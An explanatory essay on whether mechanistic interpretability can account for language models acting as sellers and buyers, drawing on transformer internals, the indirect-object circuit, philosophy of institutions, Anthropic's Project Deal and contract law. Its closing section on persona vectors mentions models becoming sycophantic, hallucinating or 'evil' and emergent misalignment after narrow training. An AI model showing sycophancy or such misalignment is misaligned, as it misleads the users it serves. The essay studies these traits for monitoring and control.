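# Whether mechanistic interpretability can explain how language models behave in social roles and institutions

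## What is a mechanistic explanation of a language model, and what is a social role?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Companies have begun to use these models as agents that send messages, operate other software and work on a task over many steps. Some do commercial work, such as selling goods or running simulated shops. In Anthropic's experiment Project Deal, models bargained with one another on behalf of people.

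Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts and operations that cause it. Their explanations describe numbers, directions and connections inside the network. A social role such as seller is described in different terms. To sell a bicycle, someone has to own it, someone else has to accept a price, and other people have to recognise that the bicycle has changed hands. Ownership can't be found in the seller's brain, and at first sight it can't be found inside a network either. It is an open question whether mechanistic explanations can still account for how models behave as sellers, buyers and agents.

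### From a prompt to the next token

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, a design that *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes in its survey of interpretability methods. Such a model turns a prompt into a next word roughly as follows.

1. The program splits the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Training has fixed these vectors in advance.
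2. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, *attention heads* move information between positions in the text. For every position, a head computes a weight for each position up to that point and copies over a mixture of what is stored there, in proportion to the weights. When the weight on an earlier word is high, researchers say that the head "attends to" that word.
3. Still within the layer, a *feed-forward* block transforms the vector at each position separately. Researchers often think of these blocks as a memory, which detects a pattern and writes out information that goes with it.
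4. After the last layer, the program converts the vector at the final position into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*. It turns the logits into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

Attention heads and feed-forward blocks never overwrite the vector they read. They add to it. Leaving out a normalisation step, and writing $x^l$ for the vectors that enter layer $l$:

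$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + \text{Attention}(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{FeedForward}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

The running total is called the *residual stream*. Because it is a sum, researchers can split a prediction into contributions from individual heads and blocks, and much of the field relies on this decomposition.

The network's *weights* are learned in training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its *activations*, the numbers it computes at each layer and token while it processes a text, vary with the prompt. So an instruction such as "you are selling this bicycle for Anna" affects the model's output only by changing the activations.

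### Reading the activations and changing them

Networks encode more properties than they have neurons by giving each property its own direction in the space of activations. Researchers call this superposition. As a result, a single neuron rarely represents just one property and may respond to several unrelated ones. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are directions or units in the activations that respond to a recognisable property of the text or situation. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) cites a large body of evidence that features take the form of directions.

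One way to find features without deciding beforehand what to look for is to train a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second, separate network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions $f_j$ from a very large dictionary, each with a strength $a_j$:

$$x \approx \sum_j a_j f_j$$

Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the strengths $a_j$, so most of the strengths are zero. A person or, often, another language model then labels each feature based on the texts where it is strong.

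A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a chosen property off the activations. For example, a researcher could collect a thousand conversations in which a model acts as seller and a thousand in which it acts as buyer, and train a probe to tell them apart. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information that distinguishes the two roles, but the network may not use it. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A powerful enough decoder could recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

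To show that a model uses a piece of information, a researcher has to intervene on its activations. *Patching* means replacing an activation from one run with the matching activation from another. In Millière and Buckner's example, the researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores the activations. The researcher then runs "The capital of Germany is", which the model normally completes with "Berlin", but replaces one component's activation with the stored one from the France prompt. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that component carries information that affects the answer. A cruder intervention, *ablation*, sets the activation to zero or to its average and records what the model then gets wrong. Both methods need a separate run for each component, so a thorough search of a large model takes a lot of computation.

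*Steering* means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations or altering a feature while the model runs. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), steering gives precise control without retraining, but it is unclear how well it generalises. A *circuit* is a set of connected components or features that carry out a computation. The usual test of a proposed circuit is to disable everything else in the network and check whether the behaviour remains.

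Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as "mechanistic". In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) identify four uses of the word, the broadest of which covers all AI interpretability research. The narrow technical use requires causal mechanisms in the network's internal representations that explain at least part of the path from input to output. Some researchers require the complete path, which would exclude most of the field's early work. A probe alone does not meet any causal definition, and neither does the remark that a language model "just predicts the next token". Millière and Buckner call that remark the Re-description Fallacy because it restates what the network does without explaining which parts produce which output, or how.

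### A worked example: the indirect object circuit

One of the most studied circuits in any language model is in GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters and is less capable than current models. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

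A simple procedure finds the answer by listing the names so far, dropping any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 attention heads implement this procedure. They worked backwards from the output, replacing activations along one path at a time with activations from sentences that contained three unrelated names.

- Closest to the output they found *name mover heads*, which attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and copy the name into the prediction. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers simulated full attention to other names. The name came out among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, against less than 20% for an average head.
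- The name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John" because of four *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject, John), which lower the name movers' attention to both occurrences of "John".
- The S-inhibition heads depend in turn on heads that are active at the second "John" and register that the name has occurred before. The signal they pass on is mainly the position of the first "John", and only to a lesser degree the name itself.

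This is a mechanistic account of a behaviour. It names the parts, describes what each one does and in what order, and supports most of its claims with experiments. When Wang and colleagues knocked out everything outside the circuit, the model kept 87% of its margin between the two names.

The paper acknowledges gaps in its explanation. Removing all the name movers at once reduced the margin by only 5%, because other heads that had been doing little started to copy the name instead. A search for the most damaging sets of heads to remove found cases where the circuit and the full model differed by 87% of the original margin. The feed-forward blocks also remained unexplained, although the model could not do the task at all without the ones after the first layer.

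The account also covers a very narrow behaviour. The sentences came from 15 templates, and the main measure compares only two names out of all the possible next words. On average the model gave "Mary" a probability of 49%, so about half went to continuations that the account does not address.

Small changes to the sentence also cause problems for the explanation. If Mary's name also occurs twice ("Mary was happy. John gave a drink to"), the stated procedure removes both names, leaving none to output. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that GPT-2 small still prefers the right name about 89% of the time. The isolated circuit favoured it by a larger margin than the whole model did, 2.72 against 2.12. They traced this to the test itself. Knocking out the rest of the network had cut every path into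 the repetition-detecting heads except the one from the second "John", which steered the circuit towards the right name. When they searched for new circuits on the altered sentences, they recovered every head of the original one plus some extra connections, so the list of parts held up better than the description of what the parts do. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) gives the list some further support, since its search started from features instead of attention heads and found matching components.

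*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026), a more recent audit, shows how easily a plausible feature can mislead. In its test of 300 such sentences, GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 in which the object was "the keys", and on only 19 of the other 255. (The test required the next word to be exactly the right name, so a harmless continuation such as "the" counted as a failure, and the scores are not comparable with the 99.3% above.) One feature, labelled "cryptographic keys", was about 56 times stronger on the failed sentences. Removing it lowered accuracy on the "keys" sentences from 6.7% to 4.4%. The feature therefore did not cause the failures, or at least not alone, even though its label suggests that the model confuses door keys with encryption keys and loses track of the names.

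Work on larger models has gone further. Moghadasi and Ghaderi cite circuit-tracing work in which Anthropic reported that a model plans ahead when it writes poetry. Detailed circuit studies still tend to examine one narrow task each. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026), for example, studies how models keep track of singular and plural entities. None of this work examines anything close to haggling over a bicycle for twenty messages, but that does not settle what the research could achieve.

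### Roles, institutions and rules that create acts

A *social role* is a position, such as seller or agent for a buyer, that carries recognised permissions, duties and expectations. An *institution* is a lasting system of roles and rules, such as a market, a firm or contract law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* defines roles by their tasks and the rules for performing them, and stresses that roles depend on each other, since nobody can sell without a buyer. Roles are also distinct from the people who hold them. A shop can replace its whole staff over ten years and still be the same shop, with the same duties to its customers.

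Philosophers call a rule *regulative* if it governs something people could do without the rule, as "Do not walk on the grass" does. *Constitutive* rules create the act they govern. Without the rules of chess, people could push carved wood around a board, but they could not checkmate anyone. The philosopher John Searle gave constitutive rules a standard form: X counts as Y in context C. Smit and Buekens (2023) explain that X is the natural object, Y is its institutional description, and C is the context in which the description holds. In their example, a person is president only because the country's governing institution recognizes them as president, not because of any physical property.

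The formula applies to acts as well as objects. Suppose Anna offers Ben her bicycle for forty pounds and he answers, "Done." The sound of the word "done" is X. Accepting the offer, and so buying the bicycle, is Y. The context C includes that the bicycle is Anna's to sell, that her offer still stands, and that they are not rehearsing a play, in which case the same words would not make a sale. Buying and selling are *institutional acts*, acts that exist only because rules like this are in force. In Searle's account, these acts exist only as long as people collectively accept them, and they create rights and duties, so Ben now owes Anna forty pounds and Anna owes Ben the bicycle.

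Searle defines institutions by his formula. The book chapter *Institutions* points out that ordinary speakers instead think of universities, hospitals and large companies, usually housed in a building. Francesco Guala disputes the formula's importance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that regulative rules are enough, provided that people have incentives to follow them and expect others to do so. The Y term then merely names a pattern of behaviour. "Sale", for example, would be a convenient word for the practice in which people hand over goods for payment and shun those who keep both. Searle replied in *Status functions and institutional facts* that the reduction fails and that his critics' theories never address the rights and duties at all. On both accounts, a sale depends on more than one party's inner workings.

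### Words, conduct and the sale itself

Suppose now that a language model writes to Ben on Anna's behalf. It writes "Forty pounds and it's yours", Ben answers "Done", and the next day Anna hands over the bicycle. People will say that the model sold a bicycle, and someone who asks for an explanation of that could want quite different things.

They might want to know why the model wrote "forty" at that point and not "fifty". This is a question about a single prediction, like why GPT-2 small writes "Mary", and patching is the natural tool for answering it.

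They might instead be asking about a pattern of behavior. Perhaps, across hundreds of conversations about bicycles, lamps and used cars, the model starts with a high price, lowers it in small steps and does not reveal Anna's lowest price. No single token shows this pattern, which persists as the goods, wording and buyers change, so an explanation of one "forty" may reveal very little about it.

Or they might be asking what made this a sale, which is an institutional act. A software test could repeat the run with the same prompt and the same replies, token for token, but with no Anna and no bicycle. If the random choices were also the same, the activations would be identical in both runs, even though someone bought something only in the first.

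These are easy to confuse. A headline saying researchers had found "the part of the network responsible for selling" could refer to a word, a habit or, less plausibly, a transfer of ownership, and each would need different evidence.

### Two opposed claims

Mechanists claim that internals explain everything the model contributes, because the weights and the prompt together fix the probability of every next token. If giving a model the role of seller changes what it writes, then some activation must differ, and a researcher can in principle find the difference, alter it and check whether the model's conduct changes too. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to accomplish other practical goals with it. The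 paper acknowledges that the field is still far from this. But a mechanist with that understanding could predict what the model will do where its role gives no guidance, and also where it breaks role, for instance by revealing Anna's lowest price. "It is acting as a seller" would still be a useful summary for people who lack the details. Anna, Ben and the courts treat the exchange as a sale, but mechanists would count that as a fact about those people and institutions, not as part of what the model contributed.

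The opposing view is that roles and institutions explain things that a model's internals cannot. Two runs with identical activations can differ in whether anything was sold, so even a complete description of the activations would not show whether a sale took place. The more ambitious claim is that roles and institutions also explain conduct. Networks with quite different weights, and human traders too, may all hide their lowest price because hiding it is to their advantage when the buyer is also hiding something and the rules allow both to keep quiet. The role, the rules and the other party then explain why the conduct recurs, and a separate circuit diagram for each network would leave out what the cases share. Defenders can add that mechanists need the institutional vocabulary to get started. Offers have no wording in common ("forty and it's yours", a completed form on an auction site),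 so a researcher looking for the circuit for making offers must already know what counts as an offer.

Mechanists and people who explain behaviour through roles can agree on much, including that the network computes every word and that making a sale takes more than a network. A *role-level description* accounts for behaviour in terms of the role held, its goals and its rules, without mentioning network internals. The two sides disagree about whether such a description explains the pattern of conduct or is only shorthand for a mechanism that nobody has found yet. One proposed test is causal abstraction, which checks whether a simple causal model and the network match under interventions on both.

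## What makes an exchange of messages between two models a sale?

*Project Deal*, an experiment that Anthropic ran in December 2025 and published in April 2026, closely resembles the imagined sale of Anna's bicycle. In the company's earlier *Project Vend*, its model Claude ran a small office shop for human customers. In *Project Deal*, Claude acted for both buyers and sellers in a market. Anthropic ran four parallel versions of this market, offering the same people's belongings in each, and only one version led to any goods changing hands.

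### Four markets, one of them real

Claude interviewed 69 employees in San Francisco who had volunteered, each for less than ten minutes, about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The organisers turned the answers into a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts, and gave each agent $100 to spend. The market was a channel in Slack, the company's messaging software. A program looped through the agents at random and let each one post an item, make an offer or close a deal. Once the market opened, the agents could not consult their owners, and the owners could not step in.

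One of the deals was for a bicycle. An employee called Rowan had told his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it advertised in that voice for any kind of bike. Celine's agent had a ten-year-old folding bike that needed repair and suggested about $75. Rowan's agent offered $55, Celine's proposed $65, and Rowan's accepted with "$65 it is!"

The four markets, or runs, differed as follows. Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's most capable model at the time and Haiku 4.5 its smallest.

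| Run | Models | Slack channel | Goods exchanged afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Opus for everyone | visible to staff | yes |
| B | Opus or Haiku, by random draw | visible to staff | no |
| C | Opus or Haiku, by random draw | hidden | no |
| D | Opus for everyone | hidden | no |

In Run A the agents listed over 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The participants then brought in the goods, including snowboards and ping-pong balls, and exchanged them. Anthropic handled payment by adjusting the value of the gift card each person received at the end, so participants did not pay one another. Nobody outside the organising team knew which run was real until the participants had answered a survey about all four.

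Across the four runs, the agents made 782 deals, 596 of which transferred nothing. Anthropic also calls those deals sales when it compares prices, but notes that "sold" there means only that the agents agreed to a simulated transaction.

### Identical activations, with and without a sale

Runs A and D used the same model to trade the same goods on behalf of the same people. Suppose the runs had matched exactly, including the prompts, the order of turns and the random choice of tokens, as in the software test of Anna's sale. Every activation would then be the same in both runs, and Rowan's agent would write "$65 it is!" in each. But after Run A, Rowan takes home a folding bike and has $65 less on his gift card, while after Run D, Celine still has the bike.

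Write $n$ for the complete record of what the network computed and $s$ for whether a sale took place. If the state of the network fixed the institutional act, there would be some function $f$ with $s = f(n)$. But here

$$n_A = n_D \quad \text{and} \quad s_A \neq s_D,$$

and no function gives two values for one input. Philosophers put this by denying that the sale *supervenes* on the network, where one set of facts supervenes on another if the first cannot differ without some difference in the second.

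The identical case is a thought experiment. The real runs diverged, as expected when the order of turns and the choice of tokens are both random. In a summary of Anthropic's technical appendix, the blogger dgallitelli gives counts for the two mixed markets that add up to 364 deals. If those counts are complete, Run D produced 232 deals and Run A produced 186. It is also unclear how closely the prompts matched. Anthropic describes one custom prompt per participant. In a footnote on the statistics, it treats each person's instructions as constant between Runs B and C, but it doesn't say the same of the full prompts in Runs A and D. The only differences dgallitelli lists between runs are the mix of models and the visibility of the channel. If the Run A prompts did include a line saying that the deals were real, the agents' activations would have differed from those in Run D almost from the start.

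The argument still holds, because it depends only on matching runs being possible, and the organisers could have used the same prompts in every run. They could even have drawn lots to choose the real run after the last deal had closed. In that case, when Rowan's agent accepted the price, the fact that decided whether Rowan had bought a bike would not yet have existed, inside the network or outside it.

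A probe trained on a model's internals to separate real deals from simulated ones would do no better than chance if the prompts were identical. With the actual runs it might do better, perhaps by picking up the name of a channel or which goods had already gone, but that would show that the prompts leaked information about the run. A probe could more plausibly detect whether the model treats a negotiation as closed, which would look the same in both runs.

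Facts about the network alone cannot settle whether Rowan bought anything, because that also depends on things outside the network. Someone who believes that physical facts settle everything can accept this, since those facts can include the bicycle, the gift cards and the brains of 69 employees.

### Is this the same point as Twin Earth?

Philosophers have used duplicates in this way since the 1970s, mostly to argue about meaning. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Hilary Putnam imagined a planet like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition, which he called XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, a person on Earth and a duplicate on the other planet can match in every internal respect that matters. Yet the person on Earth uses the word "water" to refer to H₂O, while the duplicate uses it to refer to XYZ. Putnam concluded that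 a word's meaning depends partly on the speaker's surroundings.

Tyler Burge's version, in "Individualism and the Mental" (1979), is closer to the bicycle case because he varied the social surroundings. A patient believes he has arthritis in his thigh, but he is mistaken because arthritis is a disease of the joints. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same bodily history, in a community where doctors also apply the word "arthritis" to ailments like his. There the man has a different belief, which may be true, even though nothing inside him has changed. The view that meaning or thought depends on surroundings is called *externalism*.

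Unlike Putnam's and Burge's arguments, the argument from Project Deal doesn't depend on a difference in meaning, which makes it safer and more modest. The words mean the same thing in both runs. Both agents speak the English of the same office, and "the folding bike" refers to the same object in Celine's home. The runs differ in whether the act counts as a sale. So a philosopher who rejects Putnam and Burge, and holds that meaning is entirely in the head, can still accept that Run D contained no sale.

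This claim is safer than Burge's, but less follows from it. Burge's conclusion was about beliefs, which people often cite to explain what someone did. If beliefs depend on the community, many explanations of behaviour do too. But whether "$65 it is!" completed a sale seems to be settled too late to explain why the agent wrote it.

### What the sale consisted of

If the network does not determine whether a sale took place, something else must, and the philosophers of institutions discussed in the previous section disagree about what that is.

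On Searle's account, an exchange of messages is a sale because people collectively accept that a message such as "$65 it is!" (his X) counts as a purchase (his Y) in the run that the organisers had designated as real (part of his C). People need to accept only the general rule, which then covers cases that nobody has in mind. His example is a banknote that falls through a crack in the floor of the mint, which is money although no one ever thinks of it as money. In Project Deal, the participants did not know which run was real, so they could not accept any particular deal as a purchase when it happened. But they had already accepted that they would honour whatever their agents agreed in the real market, and that covered the purchase of the bicycle.

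Guala would look for incentives and expectations instead. Celine had reason to bring in her bike after Run A because her gift card reflected the price and she expected her colleagues to bring in their things too. After Run D she had no such reason, and no one expected her to bring it in.

Brian Epstein's *The Ant Trap* (2015) separates two questions that such accounts tend to treat as one: which facts make a particular institutional fact the case (its *grounds*), and which facts put the rule itself in force (its *anchors*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a related distinction using the US Supreme Court, which consists of its judges but stays in existence because the public accepts its authority. In the bicycle case, the grounds include the messages, the two agents' authority to act for Celine and Rowan, and the fact that all this happened in Run A. The anchors are Anthropic's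 promise to carry out the deals, the volunteers' agreement to take part and, underlying both, the ordinary practice of buying and selling. The anchors were the same for all four runs, so A and D differ in only one ground.

The network produced the messages, which are among the grounds of the sale. Without them there would have been no sale in Run A either. Searle, Guala and Epstein disagree about a good deal, but on all three accounts activations matter to the sale only through the messages they produce.

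### How contract law treats automated agents

Lawyers dealt with contracts that no person had read long before language models could negotiate. In the United States, nearly every state, including California, has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Under section 14, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract by interacting with each other, even if no individual was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly bars courts from refusing to recognise a contract solely because electronic agents helped to form it, provided that the agents' actions are legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

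The most recent international text is the *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024. A model law is a draft that states can enact as their own. This one covers artificial intelligence and deals between machines (UN Information Service, 2024). Kern, in *From Code to Consent*, presents it as filling a gap, because national laws differ in how they treat declarations made by AI, and UNCITRAL's earlier texts on electronic commerce did not deal adequately with AI's autonomy.

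Four of its provisions bear on a case like Rowan's.

- An "automated system" is a computer system that can carry out actions without a person's having to review them or intervene. It may be non-deterministic (Article 1).
- A court may not deny that a contract is valid solely because no person reviewed the steps that formed it (Article 5).
- The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose action a system's output is. If they have not, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome is not enough on its own to defeat this (Article 7).
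- States may add a rule for surprises. The other side then cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it (Article 8).

A purchase in Project Deal is a good test of the last two. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. If the Model Law had applied, Article 8 would have released him from the purchase only if the seller had reason to know that he did not expect it. The seller, a colleague, had no obvious reason to suspect that.

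Another agent bought 19 ping-pong balls for $3. Its owner, Mikaela, had said it could buy itself one cheap present, and it told the seller's agent this, so dgallitelli is wrong that no agent identified itself as an AI. Anthropic keeps the balls in its office on Claude's behalf. Legally, Claude owns nothing, and Mikaela was the buyer under Article 7.

A court applying these rules never has to examine a model's internals. A United Nations document describes automated contracting as the use of systems whose outputs "are recognized as communications" that help to form a contract, such as an offer. This description is very close to Searle's formula. Internals could still matter in a limited way, because Article 8 depends on what a user could reasonably have expected, and a study showing why a model tends to overpay might be evidence of that. But that evidence would help decide only who bears the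 consequences of the message, which would already have counted as the user's action.

Anthropic's statement that legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet" is too strong on the basic question of whether such deals can bind anyone. It is fairer as a comment on what remains unsettled, including the details that businesses will want to fix by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for those details, but the European Law Institute had not approved them as of the May 2026 version.

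### The mechanists' reply

Mechanists can accept all of this and deny that it affects their explanations. In the identical case, Rowan's agent wrote "$65 it is!" in both runs because of the same activations, which had the same causes. Whether people afterwards treated the message as a purchase affects how to classify it but has no bearing on why the network produced it. Jerry Fodor made a similar reply to Burge in *Psychosemantics* (1987). He argued that what a thing can cause depends on its own local make-up, so a science of the causes of behaviour can ignore differences in the surroundings that leave the inside unchanged.

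This succeeds as a reply about the words. The model behaves the same way in Runs A and D, so comparing them cannot show that institutions explain its behavior. Evidence for that claim would have to come from cases where the behavior varies.

But if whether a message completes a sale is merely a matter of classification, then on this reply no circuit in the network is a circuit for selling. At most, there can be a circuit for writing the kind of message that completes a sale in the right circumstances. Many reasonable questions are about the sale itself, such as why Celine's bike left her home after Run A but not after Run D. The network was the same in both runs, so the difference is explained entirely by the organisers' decision about which run was real.

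A closed deal also changes what the agents do next, which the division between producing a message and classifying it leaves out. Presumably the bike was no longer available to other buyers, and Rowan's agent had $65 less to spend. The same would have been true in Run D, because the simulated markets had their own rules, much as a player who buys a street in Monopoly owns it for the rest of the game. So even the runs in which nothing was transferred contained limited institutional facts, and these affected later behaviour. A mechanist will point out that they could do so only by changing the text that the agents read, which is true but leaves open whether the rule or the text better explains what the agents did next.

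### The same role with a different model

Runs B and C reverse the comparison by changing the network while keeping the rules, the goods and the owners' instructions the same. A random draw decided who got Opus and who got Haiku in each run, so 28 participants had one model in Run B and the other in Run C.

The same folding bike, with the same seller and the same buyer, went for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did. A lab-grown ruby fetched $65 from Opus, which asked for $60 and let several buyers bid the price up. Haiku asked for $40 and came down to $35. Anecdotes like these could be luck, so Anthropic also fitted a regression to all 782 deals. In simplified notation, the price of item $i$ in run $r$ is

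$$\text{price}_{ir} = \alpha_i + \gamma_r + \beta_s\,\text{OpusSeller}_{ir} + \beta_b\,\text{OpusBuyer}_{ir} + \varepsilon_{ir}.$$

The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for fixed features of the item, such as its quality, and $\gamma_r$ accounts for features specific to the run. Each indicator equals 1 when Opus is on that side of the deal, and $\varepsilon_{ir}$ is the unexplained remainder. The estimates were $\beta_s = +\$2.68$ and $\beta_b = -\$2.45$. An item sold by Opus to Haiku should therefore cost about \$5.13 more than the same item sold by Haiku to Opus, in a market where the median price was \$12.

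Anthropic also examined whether participants' instructions to their agents mattered. Some participants had asked for a friendly approach, and one had told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Claude read the interviews and judged who had asked for aggressive bargaining, about 41% of participants according to dgallitelli. The table compares the two kinds of effect. The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no effect, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05.

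| Comparison | Estimated effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Opus instead of Haiku: deals per participant | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Opus seller: price of the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Opus buyer: price of the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Opus seller: chance that an item sells | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
| Aggressive seller: chance that an item sells | +5.2 points | 0.43 |
| Aggressive seller: price, allowing for asking price | +$0.95 | 0.275 |
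| Aggressive buyer: price | +$0.56 | 0.778 |

Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item before the adjustment. They had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which accounted for almost all of the $6 gap.

This result is hard to explain by the agents' roles. A description of the role of Celine's agent would be the same in Runs B and C, including the instructions about style, but the price depended on which model filled the role. The style instructions changed how the agents talked but had no detectable effect on prices. Rowan's agent, for example, stayed in character as a cowboy from one listing to the next.

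The result does not support an explanation based on roles, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic assigned the models at random, whereas the participants chose their own instructions, and people who ask for hard bargaining may differ in other ways. The estimates for instructions are also imprecise. The figure for aggressive buyers and its p-value imply a 95% range from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more, which includes a saving as large as the one from having Opus. The model and the instructions had effects of similar size on the chance of selling an item, and neither effect was statistically significant. So dgallitelli goes too far in calling prompting a placebo here. Anthropic also notes some tension between its result and Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affect how their agents perform.

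The asking price is part of the agent's goals, so it belongs in any role-level description. Higher asking prices went along with higher sale prices, though this may be partly because people ask more for better things. The agent's manner of bargaining, which is also part of its role, seems to have made little difference to the sale price, but the asking price may have made a large one.

Opus's advantage shows that something about the networks affects the price, but it isn't a mechanistic finding either, because Anthropic did not examine any activations. Saying that Opus bargains better than Haiku doesn't explain the parts and operations involved any more than saying that Celine bargains better than Rowan would.

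The owners could not have told from the results which model they had. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06, on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides. Of the 28 owners who had Opus in one run and Haiku in another, 17 preferred the bundle of goods from their Opus run and 11 preferred the one from their Haiku run, a split that could easily be due to chance. Satisfaction with individual deals was 0.22 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, but this difference was not significant either. Only 52 of the 69 owners finished the survey.

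All these figures come from a small pilot in which volunteers from a single AI company traded mostly cheap things with colleagues for one week, using money from their employer. Anthropic ran and analysed the experiment itself, and dgallitelli notes that it neither registered its analysis in advance nor released the data. Deals did not happen at random, so if Opus was better at finding good opportunities, the price estimates may overstate how well it haggled. A fairer comparison of the effects of role and network would randomise the instructions and asking prices as well as the models.

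## How does a network represent the role it has been given?

In Run A of Project Deal, a single network bargained for all 69 people. Rowan's cowboy and Celine's seller ran on the same weights and differed only in their input text, so any effect of their roles on their output must have come through the activations. Researchers have searched the activations of smaller, openly available models for the characters that prompts assign, usually with one simple calculation.

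### Averaging, subtracting and adding

Researchers call the method *difference of means*. To apply it to selling, a researcher would run a model many times with a prompt that makes it a seller and many times with one that makes it a buyer, asking the same questions each time. The researcher records the activations at one layer while the model writes its replies, averages them within each group, and subtracts:

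$$v = \bar h_{\text{seller}} - \bar h_{\text{buyer}}$$

Whatever varies at random from reply to reply tends to cancel out in the averages, which leaves the systematic differences between the groups. Projecting a new activation $h$ onto the vector measures how far it lies in the seller direction, and adding a multiple of the vector steers the model:

$$s(h) = \frac{\langle h, v\rangle}{\lVert v\rVert}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

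Here $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the dot product of $h$ and $v$, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and $\lVert v\rVert$ is the length of $v$. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards the seller condition, and a negative one pushes it towards the buyer condition.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but this invented example uses two to show the arithmetic. Suppose two seller replies have activations (3, 5) and (5, 5), and two buyer replies have (0, 2) and (2, 0). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so their difference is $v$ = (3, 4), which has length 5. The seller average scores 6.4 when projected onto the direction of $v$, and the buyer average scores 1.4. A new reply with activation (2, 1) scores 2.0, so it looks like a buyer's. Adding half of $v$ moves it to (3.5, 3), which scores 4.5, and adding all of $v$ instead moves it to (5, 5), which scores 7.0, slightly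 above the seller average.

Now suppose the seller replies also happened to be more polite, and that a separate comparison of polite and curt replies gave the vector $u$ = (0, 2). Part of $v$ is then politeness. The researcher can subtract the part of $v$ that lies along $u$:

$$v - \frac{\langle v, u\rangle}{\lVert u\rVert^2}\,u = (3, 4) - \frac{8}{4}(0, 2) = (3, 0)$$

This only removes differences that somebody has thought to measure. A researcher who overlooked politeness would steer with (3, 4) and might report it as a seller vector, even though it worked partly by making the model polite.

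### Vectors for character traits

Chen, Arditi and colleagues applied the method to character traits in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They prompted a model to show a trait in one condition and suppress it in the other, as described in *Where is the Mind?* (2026). They extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). The procedure can start from just a plain-language description of the trait, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Developers can then monitor the trait by projection or suppress it with a negative $\alpha$.

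Further training on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly in general, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Chen and colleagues' vectors also predicted and controlled personality shifts that came from narrow training rather than from a prompt. *Where is the Mind?* argues that these directions must already exist in the weights, and that the extra training only moves the activations along them.

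*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports the claim that persona vectors exist early in pretraining. It took vectors from 14 saved stages of a base model, which has learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant, and added them to the finished chat model Apertus-8B-Instruct. The "evil" vector taken after 210 billion tokens of training raised the chat model's evil score by 10.9 points, and the one taken after 420 billion tokens raised it by 43.8. Vectors from all 14 stages had a statistically significant effect, but the effect did not grow steadily with training, and the vectors from the last four stages were added at a higher strength.

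### The Assistant Axis

Evil and sycophancy are traits, and a seller might have both or neither. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied roles more directly, using a list of 275 that included lawyers, consultants, ghosts and hives. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 replies from each of three models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Another language model judged how fully each reply expressed the role. Lu and colleagues discarded the replies that failed and averaged the activations from the rest to get a vector for each role.

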